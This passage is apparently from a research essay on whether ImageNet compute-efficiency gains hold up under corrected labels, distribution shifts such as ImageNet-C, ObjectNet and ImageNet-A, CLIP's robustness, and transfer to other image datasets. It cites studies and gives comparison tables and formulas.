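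Wrong labels are most common among the images that nearly every network misses. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 networks trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 validation images that all of them got wrong. Of these, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images, according to annotations by Volkov and colleagues. Only 11% of the 1,892 show a single, correctly labeled object. In a separate relabeling of ImageNet-V2, 67% of such images had a wrong label.

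Guo reports that the relabelings by Beyer and by Volkov and colleagues disagree about whether the original label is correct on 14% of images. But when Guo rescored 103 networks with corrected labels on a set of especially hard ImageNet images, none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

### What label habits do to a compute ratio

Smaller gains under new labels don't necessarily mean a smaller compute ratio, for the same reason that smaller gains on a harder test set don't. The ratio changes only if one method gets more of its score from matching ImageNet's labeling habits than the other does, so that networks with equal scores on the old labels score differently on the new ones.

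There isn't much room for such a difference at AlexNet's level of accuracy. AlexNet is wrong on 43.6% of images by the old labels and on 37.1% by the labels of Beyer and colleagues, so most of its errors are real recognition failures. ViT-3B is wrong on 10.5% by the old labels and on only about 2% after careful review. Hernandez and Brown also set their thresholds in top-5 accuracy, which counts a network as correct if the expected label is among its top five guesses.

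Any bias may favor AlexNet, because longer training seems to strengthen labeling habits. When Beyer and colleagues tripled the training of ResNet-152 from 90 to 270 epochs, its accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the old labels and fell by 0.3 on the new ones. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, while EfficientNet-b0 matched it after only four, so AlexNet had more opportunity to learn such habits. Even if these habits gave EfficientNet-b0 two more points than they gave AlexNet, about the difference between EVA-02 and GPT-4o, the 44-fold gain would still be about 21-fold.

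Near 88%, the same uncertainty about labels has a much larger effect, because extra compute buys so little accuracy there. The formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives a rough idea of how much. At AlexNet's level, doubling the compute adds about 1.9 points. At 88%, if compute and data limit accuracy equally, each factor in the formula is about 0.94, and doubling the compute adds

$$0.94 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \times 0.107 \approx 0.006,$$

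or 0.6 points on the old labels. With the slope of 0.51 among strong networks, that is about 0.3 points on the new ones. The table shows how far the compute ratio would move if two methods tied on the old labels but differed on the new ones.

| Difference on new labels (points) | Change in ratio at AlexNet's level | Change in ratio near 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
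| 1 | 1.4-fold | 10-fold |

Differences of this size do occur. On the old labels, Noisy Student leads BiT-L by 0.83 points, which would count as a 2.7-fold saving in compute if both had used the same amount, but the saving disappears on the new labels. Three other networks in the same study score between 82.6% and 82.8% on the old labels but differ by up to 0.6 points on the new ones, although one of them trained on extra images.

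The error can go in either direction, since the old labels also failed to show much of the improvement from ViT-3B to Greedy Soups. A compute ratio measured near 90% accuracy could therefore be several times too high or too low. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time drops below one month in this same range, which is another reason not to rely on that figure. Hernandez and Brown's second threshold, ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76% top-1, is much safer because gains on the old labels still carried over almost in full at that level.

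## Different photographs of the same objects

ImageNet-V2 and the relabeled test sets contain the same kind of pictures as ImageNet. To see whether newer networks keep their advantage on other kinds, researchers have tested them on drawings, blurred images and photos of household objects at odd angles, using ImageNet's category names.

A natural distribution shift comes from unmodified images collected in a different way. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing test images, for example by adding noise. Natural shifts are closer to the images a classifier is used on, but lighting, background and type of object can all change at once, so it is hard to tell which change lowered accuracy. With a synthetic shift, researchers know exactly what changed and can adjust its strength.

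### How five test sets depart from ImageNet

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include grainy noise, motion blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression. The labels stay the same, and networks must not be trained on the corruptions.

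The other four sets contain natural shifts. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected new photographs in which the background, the rotation of the object and the camera angle vary at random, so a network can't rely on, say, chairs standing upright in dining rooms. They report that performance fell by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks. The dataset shares 113 categories with ImageNet. It has its own biases because it contains only movable indoor objects that many people own, as *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out. The same paper questioned some of the labels but still found a large drop after allowing for the questionable ones.

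ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches for all 1,000.

ImageNet-A is a collection of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 categories that are hard to confuse and downloaded pictures of them from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The team ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture, and discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. It also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then picked clear, valid images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the networks misclassified 8,925, and the team shortlisted 1,452 of those and kept 80.

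Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers also score 90% or more on ImageNet's usual pictures of the same 200 categories, but DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scores about 2% on ImageNet-A. After examining tens of thousands of candidate images, the team concluded that networks rely heavily on color, texture and background, such as associating wood with nails and snow with shovels.

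### Robustness apart from accuracy

Networks that are more accurate on the standard test set usually do better on a shifted one too, so a high score on the shifted set doesn't by itself show that a network copes well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two imaginary models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted images, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points and the second lost 14.

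Their measure compares each model with what one would expect from its standard accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta$ be the linear trend, which gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary ImageNet networks have at each level of standard accuracy. The effective robustness of $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

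If the trend predicted 68% for a model at 80% and 80% for a model at 90%, the first imaginary model would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4. Taori and colleagues fit $\beta$ only to standard networks, which are trained on ImageNet's training images without any technique for improving robustness. They fit it on a logit scale, $\log(a/(1-a))$ for an accuracy $a$, which is similar to the probit scale.

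A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Some researchers train networks on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors. Taori and colleagues found that this training gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames chosen to make each classifier fail. But it also made the networks less accurate overall, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and similar variants were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the plain network. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under distribution shift that a technique produces.

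Effective robustness determines how the compute ratio changes under distribution shift. The ratio rises if the newer network has higher effective robustness than AlexNet and falls if it has lower, because higher effective robustness lets the newer network reach AlexNet's score on the shifted test set sooner in training.

### What 204 models show

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, about 100 times as many model evaluations as in earlier work. The trend fitted the standard networks very well on several natural shifts, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust (a set of video frames), and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust (a similar set whose categories match ImageNet's less well).

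The networks in this comparison range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, which came out seven years later. Newer architectures were more accurate on both standard and shifted images, but their accuracy on shifted images rose little more than the improvement in standard accuracy would predict. This preserves the compute ratio, which requires only that old and new designs follow the same trend.

The 44-fold figure is only accurate to within a factor of about two on ObjectNet, even though the trend there looks almost perfect on a graph. With a fit of 0.95, the typical distance from the line is $\sqrt{1-0.95}$, or 22%, of the overall spread, compared with about 6% on ImageNet-V2. Judging by the published accuracies of the standard networks, this corresponds to about two points of ImageNet accuracy near AlexNet's level, which is equivalent to roughly doubling the compute. If EfficientNet-b0 missed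 the ObjectNet trend by that much relative to AlexNet, the 44-fold gain would become 21-fold or 92-fold. This is a rough conversion, and part of the scatter comes from the limited number of test images.

Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images, a quarter, and so on down to 1/32. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the ImageNet-V2 trend. They also stayed on it when the team cut the number of categories to 500, 250 or 125. A modern design that is inaccurate for lack of data therefore follows the same trend as an old design that is inaccurate for other reasons. EfficientNet-b0 is inaccurate after four epochs for a slightly different reason, lack of training time, but the result makes it more plausible that it follows the trend too.

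### ImageNet-A and the AlexNet threshold

On ImageNet-A, the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy because the test set contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. Less accurate networks score close to 0.5%, the same as random guessing among 200 categories. For more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ordinary images of these categories brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

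A compute ratio at AlexNet's level is meaningless on ImageNet-A, because its pictures were selected for ResNet-50's mistakes. AlexNet is far less accurate than ResNet-50, so it scores about the same on them as a network with random weights. A newer design would match that score before any training, and the ratio would be infinite. A higher threshold could be used, but a comparison with ResNet-50 itself would be unfair, since any network that makes somewhat different mistakes has an advantage on these pictures.

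Comparing networks well above the bend would make more sense, but the curve there is so steep that a gap of 8 points on ImageNet-A corresponds to a gap of one point or less on ordinary pictures of the same objects. Tests filtered against existing models can also become easy quickly. Taori and colleagues mention Swag, a language test built this way. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about as well as a human expert.

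### Small networks and corrupted images

Most of the networks that held the efficiency record are small and were designed to save compute. They might therefore be worse at something that ImageNet's clean photographs don't test. The table lists some of them next to larger networks of similar accuracy. The corruption scores are averages over many kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. All figures come from Taori and colleagues.

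| Network | Original test set (%) | Distance from ImageNet-V2 trend (points) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | −0.3 | 21.6 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | +0.1 | 20.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 69.4 | −0.5 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | +0.5 | 35.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | +1.0 | 38.8 |
| VGG-13 | 69.9 | −0.3 | 28.5 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | −0.3 | 31.3 |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.9 | −0.1 | 34.0 |
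| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −0.8 | 41.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 76.5 | −0.8 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | +0.3 | 49.8 |

ShuffleNet v2, MobileNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 are slightly below the trend on ImageNet-V2, but so are AlexNet, both VGG networks and ResNet-50. Relative to the trend, EfficientNet-b0 is half a point lower than AlexNet. The gap was the same in the scores from Touvron's and Recht's teams, and it would reduce the 44-fold gain to about 37-fold. But GoogLeNet was 0.6 points below the line in that earlier comparison and is 1.0 above it here. Taori and colleagues fitted their own line and used a version of ImageNet-V2 with different image compression, so a difference of about a point from the trend may reflect details of the test as much as the design of the network.

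The networks differ much more on corrupted images. Four networks that score between 69% and 70% on the original test set differ by more than 10 points on corrupted images. ShuffleNet v2 does 4 points worse than ResNet-18, but VGG-13, which is large and inefficient, does even worse. EfficientNet-b0 scores about 2 points higher than ResNet-50 and 6 points lower than Inception v3. Small networks as a group don't stand out, although ShuffleNet v2 and SqueezeNet are weak on corrupted images.

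SqueezeNet matters because its accuracy is right at the threshold. It was designed to match AlexNet's accuracy with one fiftieth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It does so on clean images but is less accurate than AlexNet on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that SqueezeNet's errors on ImageNet-C were 4% higher than AlexNet's on average and 34% higher under JPEG compression. SqueezeNet would therefore miss a threshold set at AlexNet's performance on ImageNet-C.

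The drop in accuracy on the probit scale gives a rough estimate of how corruption changes the record holders' compute ratios. From clean to corrupted images, AlexNet falls by 0.95, ShuffleNet v2 by 1.01 and EfficientNet-b0 by 0.88. If uniformly harder images would have lowered all three equally, and if the differences also hold partway through training, ShuffleNet v2 would be about two points short near AlexNet's accuracy, and its ratio would fall from 25 to about 11. EfficientNet-b0 would be nearly three points ahead, and its ratio would rise from 44 to nearly 130. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the choice of network clearly affects the gain more on corrupted images than on natural photographs.

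Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked whether newer networks cope better with corruption than their accuracy alone would suggest. They counted the errors that corruption adds and divided by the number it adds for AlexNet. For network $f$ and corruption $c$ at strengths $s$ from 1 to 5, with $E$ for the error rate,

$$\text{relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

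The result averaged 105% for ResNet-50 over the 15 corruptions, so ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some later designs did better, including DenseNet-121 (92.8%) and ResNeXt-50 (88.6%). DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but fewer on corrupted ones.

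The scatter in the corruption column shows how results vary under noise and blur, but it is a poor guide to how an efficiency gain would fare on other photographs, such as those in ObjectNet. Among models with a robustness technique or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNet-V2. Networks trained on one type of corruption mostly became robust to that type alone.

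### Models trained on broader data

The clearest exceptions to the trend are models trained on other images. On ImageNet-V2, the early ones did only slightly better than the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures and 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google had no effective robustness, so quantity alone didn't help. On ImageNet-R, the advantage of broader data reached 29 points.

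CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned web images, departs much further from the trend on several test sets at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, note that most ImageNet networks lose 12 points on ImageNet-V2 while CLIP loses only 6. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, give scores for one version of CLIP without any further training:

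| Test set | Accuracy of CLIP (%) |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-C (average) | 25.5 |

On the original test set, this model is worse than ResNet-18. On ImageNet-A, it recognizes nearly half the pictures, while an ImageNet-trained network of the same accuracy would be close to guessing. On ImageNet-R, it beats the best network trained without extra data that Taori and colleagues tested, which scored 57.8%. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have only 200 categories, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 66.7%. CLIP's advantage doesn't seem to extend to synthetic corruption. The model loses 41 points on ImageNet-C, while ResNet-50 loses 35 on Taori and colleagues' corrupted images, although the two averages may not cover the same corruption strengths.

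With models like this, the choice of test set can greatly change a compute ratio. The ImageNet-V2 line predicts that an ordinary network with CLIP's 66.7% accuracy on the original images would score 54% on ImageNet-V2. An ordinary network would need about 73% on the original images to match CLIP's 60.9% on ImageNet-V2. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, going from 66.7% to 73% with the methods and data of 2012 takes nearly 30 times as much compute. A compute ratio between CLIP and an ordinary network would therefore change almost 30-fold between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the two most similar test sets in the table. A ratio couldn't be calculated for a threshold of 60% on ImageNet-R, because no ImageNet-only network in the study reached that level.

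The 44-fold gain avoids this problem because all the networks behind it learned from the same images.

### Why CLIP follows a different line

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways besides its training images. It learns by matching pictures to their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each category. CLIP's robustness advantage would count as algorithmic progress if it came from this way of learning, but as progress in data if it came from the training images.

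Fang and colleagues separated these explanations by training on the same images with both methods. They traced part of ImageNet's training set back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 images. For 94% of the images, this text included the name of the image's category. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The networks trained on text followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet networks, so learning from language did not by itself make them more robust.

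In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language from a broader dataset. They first trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures without using the captions. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet's category names, used any matches as labels and discarded the rest of the text. This ordinary classifier was about as accurate as one trained in CLIP's way on the same data. They also found that CLIP's training objective and the texts it uses for classification contributed little or nothing to robustness. The size of the training set isn't the cause either, since training on a random part of it lowers accuracy without moving a network off its trend. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust almost entirely because its training images are more diverse.

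The best network in the caption experiment reached only 31.5% on the original test set, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only in strong models. But the two experiments support each other, and together they make a strong case that the data matters most. Language still helped indirectly. Captions are available for hundreds of millions of pictures that nobody has sorted into categories, so learning from captions made it practical to use such varied data. Dividing improvements strictly into better methods and better data leaves out this contribution.

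### Robustness or familiarity

If CLIP's training images include many sketches, ImageNet-Sketch isn't much of a shift for CLIP. Taori and colleagues had already raised this doubt about the Instagram-trained networks and ImageNet-R, because nobody outside the company knew how many paintings and cartoons the Instagram images contained. If a model's training images did include many such pictures, a high score would reflect that exposure and might not carry over to a kind of picture the model had never seen.

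*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the idea directly by removing from a CLIP-style training set every image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are, and training new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set. Close matches between training and test images therefore can't fully explain CLIP's robustness.

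The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker form of the objection. Removing the sketches that most resemble the test images leaves other sketches, from which a model could learn how objects look as line drawings. Whether this counts as familiarity or robustness is partly a matter of definition. The label doesn't change the compute ratio, but the difference matters to a forecaster who expects CLIP's advantage to appear on unfamiliar kinds of images.

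Training methods can also move a network off the trend, at least for renditions. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a network trained with unusually strong image distortions, and 22.7 points for an adversarially trained one. Both networks learned only from ImageNet's images. The networks in the efficiency study used ordinary training methods, so this doesn't affect the 44-fold figure, but efficiency gains measured on networks trained with newer methods could look quite different on ImageNet-R.

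### Where the trend reverses

A compute ratio carries over to a new test set only if networks that do better on the old one also do better on the new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that the opposite can happen. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, giving each digit a color that hinted at the answer and making some of the training labels wrong. The networks trained until they had memorized every label, and were then tested on new digits whose colors were a less reliable hint. Accuracy on these digits rose with accuracy on digits colored as in training when few labels were wrong, but fell with it when many were.

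Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 models on satellite photographs, where the region of the world was correlated with the label. The same reversal appeared among the models that had memorized noisy labels. It disappeared when the labels were clean or when the models did not memorize the noisy ones, for example because training ended early.

A simple linear model explains why memorizing matters. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to use features that have nothing to do with the object. This does little harm until a shift changes those features. Suppose the classifier uses $m$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift pushes against these weights with average strength $\gamma$ and varies by $\sigma$, and $C$ is the largest score the classifier gives to any example in the class. If $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma m$, the shift turns a correct answer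 into a wrong one with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

This becomes nearly certain as the classifier uses more irrelevant features. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds more wrong labels to memorize. In the linear experiments, larger noisy datasets improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data.

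ImageNet has wrong labels too, but a reversal seems unlikely at AlexNet's level of accuracy. EfficientNet-b0 has little chance to memorize anything in four epochs, so any harm from memorized labels would probably be greater for AlexNet, which trains for 90, and would raise the ratio. The standard networks also show a clear positive trend on ImageNet's natural shifts. Sanyal and colleagues cite two other studies that found such a trend in most datasets but not all, so it may not hold on a new kind of image.

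### Rankings that change with the severity of the shift

Most shifted test sets have a single level of difficulty. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet categories with 14 kinds of shift, such as snow or a cartoon style, each at gradually increasing strength. They filtered out pictures that no longer showed the right object and tested more than 40 classifiers on the remaining 192,168 images.

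The ranking of architectures stayed the same at every strength of the cartoon style but changed with the strength of the painting style. ViT, an early transformer network for images, lost the least accuracy when the painting style was faint and more than the others when it was strong. No single compute ratio could then describe efficiency on "paintings", because the best design would depend on whether the threshold was set on faintly or heavily painted images.

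Dünkel and colleagues also report the relative error measure from ImageNet-C, on which AlexNet scores 1. All the newer networks they compared scored below 1, meaning they lost less accuracy than AlexNet, but their scores varied widely. ViT scored 0.93, ResNet-152 scored 0.79, and DeiT3, the same kind of network as ViT with a newer training recipe, scored 0.61. Pretraining ViT without labels on ImageNet images lowered its score to between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the method, while pretraining it with labels on a much larger collection lowered it to 0.72.

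These results seem to conflict with the conclusion that only the data matters, since some of the largest improvements came from training differently on the same images. But the two kinds of study measure different things. Dünkel and colleagues measure how much accuracy a network loses, without comparing that loss with the trend for networks of similar accuracy, and they acknowledge that larger models do better partly because they are more accurate to begin with. Their images are also generated. For real photographs, the evidence from Taori's and Fang's teams seems stronger, but it comes from older architectures and training recipes.

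The type of shift can matter as much as its severity. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of adjusting CLIP during testing, using only the unlabeled test images. Without adjustment, CLIP averages 57.2% accuracy on the four natural shifts and 25.5% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. TPS, the best method for natural shifts, raised these figures to 63.0% and 27.4%. BATCLIP, the best method for corrupted images, reached 30.9% on ImageNet-C but only 57.5% on the natural shifts. A third method, BCA, matched BATCLIP on the natural shifts but fell to 3.9% on ImageNet-C.

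## Whether ImageNet gains carry over to other visual tasks

The shifted test sets all use ImageNet's categories, so they can't show whether a method that improved on ImageNet also got better at other tasks, such as grading eye disease or identifying fish. A method has general visual competence to the extent that it does well on visual problems its designers never tuned it for. Researchers can only test a sample of these problems, and most of the ones they have tested are other classification tasks.

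Researchers test a method on a new task by fine-tuning or retraining. Fine-tuning continues training an ImageNet-trained network on the new images, while retraining keeps only the architecture and starts from random weights. A good result from fine-tuning may be due to what the network learned from ImageNet's photographs rather than to its design. Retraining removes the advantage of that earlier training, so it is more relevant to a compute ratio, which compares methods rather than finished networks.

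### Fine-tuning on standard datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 smaller datasets. These covered subjects such as food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures and scenes, and had 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. When they fine-tuned the networks on each dataset, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.96 with average accuracy on the 12 datasets. The correlation was 0.99 when they froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its final features.

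The 0.99 correlation depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues found it after retraining all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. With publicly available versions, the correlation fell to 0.37, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They traced the drop to four settings commonly used to train Inception networks, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to each label. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but with frozen features they lowered accuracy on other tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Training settings that slightly improve ImageNet accuracy can therefore produce worse features for other tasks. Fine-tuning removed most of this loss in accuracy.

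Both correlations also use averages over 12 datasets, which hides a lot of variation. On Stanford Cars alone, the published fine-tuning scores give a correlation of only about 0.5.

### Fine-tuning on practical datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems. They tuned the training settings for each network, from AlexNet (56.5% ImageNet accuracy) to EfficientNet-B4 (83.4%). The table gives some of the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row. The slope is the number of points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70%.

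| Dataset | AlexNet | VGG-13 with batch normalization | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B4 | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap images | 63.6 | 75.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 88.4 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 92.8 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 82.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
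| Land use in satellite images | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

Progress since AlexNet clearly carried over. EfficientNet-B0 beats AlexNet on all six datasets, and AlexNet has the lowest score of all 19 networks on five of them. Above 70% ImageNet accuracy, however, better ImageNet networks did little or no better on four datasets. Even on the protein images, where scores rise fastest with ImageNet accuracy, 13 more points on ImageNet come with a gain of fewer than four points. VGG-13 scores six points below EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet but beats it on five of the six datasets, although its lead on satellite images is only 0.05 points.

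A flat line could mean that a dataset has no room left for improvement. That probably explains the satellite images, where nearly every network exceeds 98.5%. It doesn't explain the eye disease data, which come from a Kaggle competition. Fang and colleagues added stronger image distortions, larger images and extra training data, and their networks improved by at least 0.03 on the competition's score, which has a maximum of 1. The improved ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much larger ResNet-152 only 0.890, while the winning entry had 0.936. (The local test set for this dataset has just 732 images, so small differences in its row of the table mean little.)

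### Why the two studies differ

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters most. They found that all 12 datasets from the earlier study came from the web, often through the same kind of keyword search that produced ImageNet. The six practical datasets differ more from ImageNet than those 12 do, by a standard measure that compares a network's representations of two image collections.

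They also considered whether their setup or the small number of classes, two to 28 in the practical datasets, could explain the result. They again found a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy when they used their own setup to repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. This rules out their setup as the cause, but one dataset is weak evidence that the number of classes doesn't matter. The two studies' training sets are similar in size, and a network's number of parameters didn't predict its scores either.

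Some of the contrast comes from how the studies report their results. Kornblith and colleagues give one correlation for average performance across datasets, while Fang and colleagues give a separate correlation for each dataset, which is bound to be noisier. But chance can't explain the whole contrast. On four of the six datasets, a network's average score on the other practical datasets predicted its rank significantly better than ImageNet accuracy did. The practical tasks evidently share some demands that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure well.

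*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) found a similar pattern on nine ecology tasks, including recognizing plankton under a microscope and telling individual beluga whales apart. Across 46 networks with frozen features, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average ecology score. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among networks above 75% ImageNet accuracy. Two large networks, DINOv2 and AIMv2, both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but on the ecology tasks DINOv2 scores 41.7 and AIMv2 scores 36.9.

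Stevens estimates from these correlations that choosing between two networks by ImageNet accuracy gives the worse one about 22% of the time, or 30% of the time among networks above 75% accuracy. However, the formula behind these estimates is meant for Kendall's rank correlation, which is not the one used here. For roughly normal data, the figures would be closer to 31% and 36%. The networks were also trained on very different images, so *BioBench* can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

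### Retraining from random weights

When Kornblith and colleagues trained their 16 networks from random weights on each dataset, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on those datasets fell from 0.96 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones. They suggest that a network's capacity and the assumptions built into its design both improve ImageNet accuracy, and that capacity matters less when there is little training data.

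A high correlation in this experiment isn't by itself evidence about efficiency, because the 16 networks use very different amounts of compute. If larger networks do better everywhere, accuracy on any two large datasets will correlate even if methods haven't improved. Comparing individual pairs of networks is more informative, so the table shows three small designs retrained on each dataset. Inception v1 is GoogLeNet with batch normalization, and an automated search produced NASNet-A Mobile.

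| Dataset | Training images | Inception v1 | MobileNet v1 | NASNet-A Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Birdsnap | 47,386 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
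| Aircraft | 6,667 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 75.1 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 5,011 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| Textures | 3,760 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 |
| Pets | 3,680 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 69.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 63.5 |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 85.8 |

GoogLeNet and MobileNet v1 each once held the ImageNet efficiency record. Every network in this experiment trained for 20,000 steps of 256 images, so the compute of each final run depends only on the network's compute per image. Hernandez and Brown count 2.00 billion FLOPs per image for GoogLeNet and 0.57 billion for MobileNet v1. MobileNet v1 therefore used about 3.5 times less compute on each new dataset. Its average score on these datasets was 0.7 points lower than GoogLeNet's, compared with 1.2 points lower on ImageNet. This part of the efficiency gain seems to carry over, though less well to birds and aircraft.

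NASNet-A Mobile, by contrast, ties with Inception v1 on ImageNet but scores lower on ten of the other 12 datasets, by 4.5 points on average over all 12. Two methods that count as equally good at the ImageNet threshold can therefore score very differently on other datasets. EfficientNet-b0 also came from an automated search, but Kornblith and colleagues didn't test it, so whether it shares this weakness is an open question.

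### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

Most of those datasets are small, and a design may do badly on 3,000 images because it needs more data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem in *ImageNot* by building a dataset of ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but different in almost every other way.

They started from LAION-5B, a public collection of over five billion captioned web images, and searched the captions for nouns from WordNet. They removed nouns that belong to an ImageNet category or had too few images. For each remaining class, they selected the images whose captions were closest to the dictionary definition, as judged by RoBERTa, a text-only language model. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell whether an image came from ImageNet or the new dataset was right 97% of the time.

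Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures on ImageNot from random weights. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they might have kept tuning a network that ranked too low until it reached its expected position. To guard against this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if some network failed to train.

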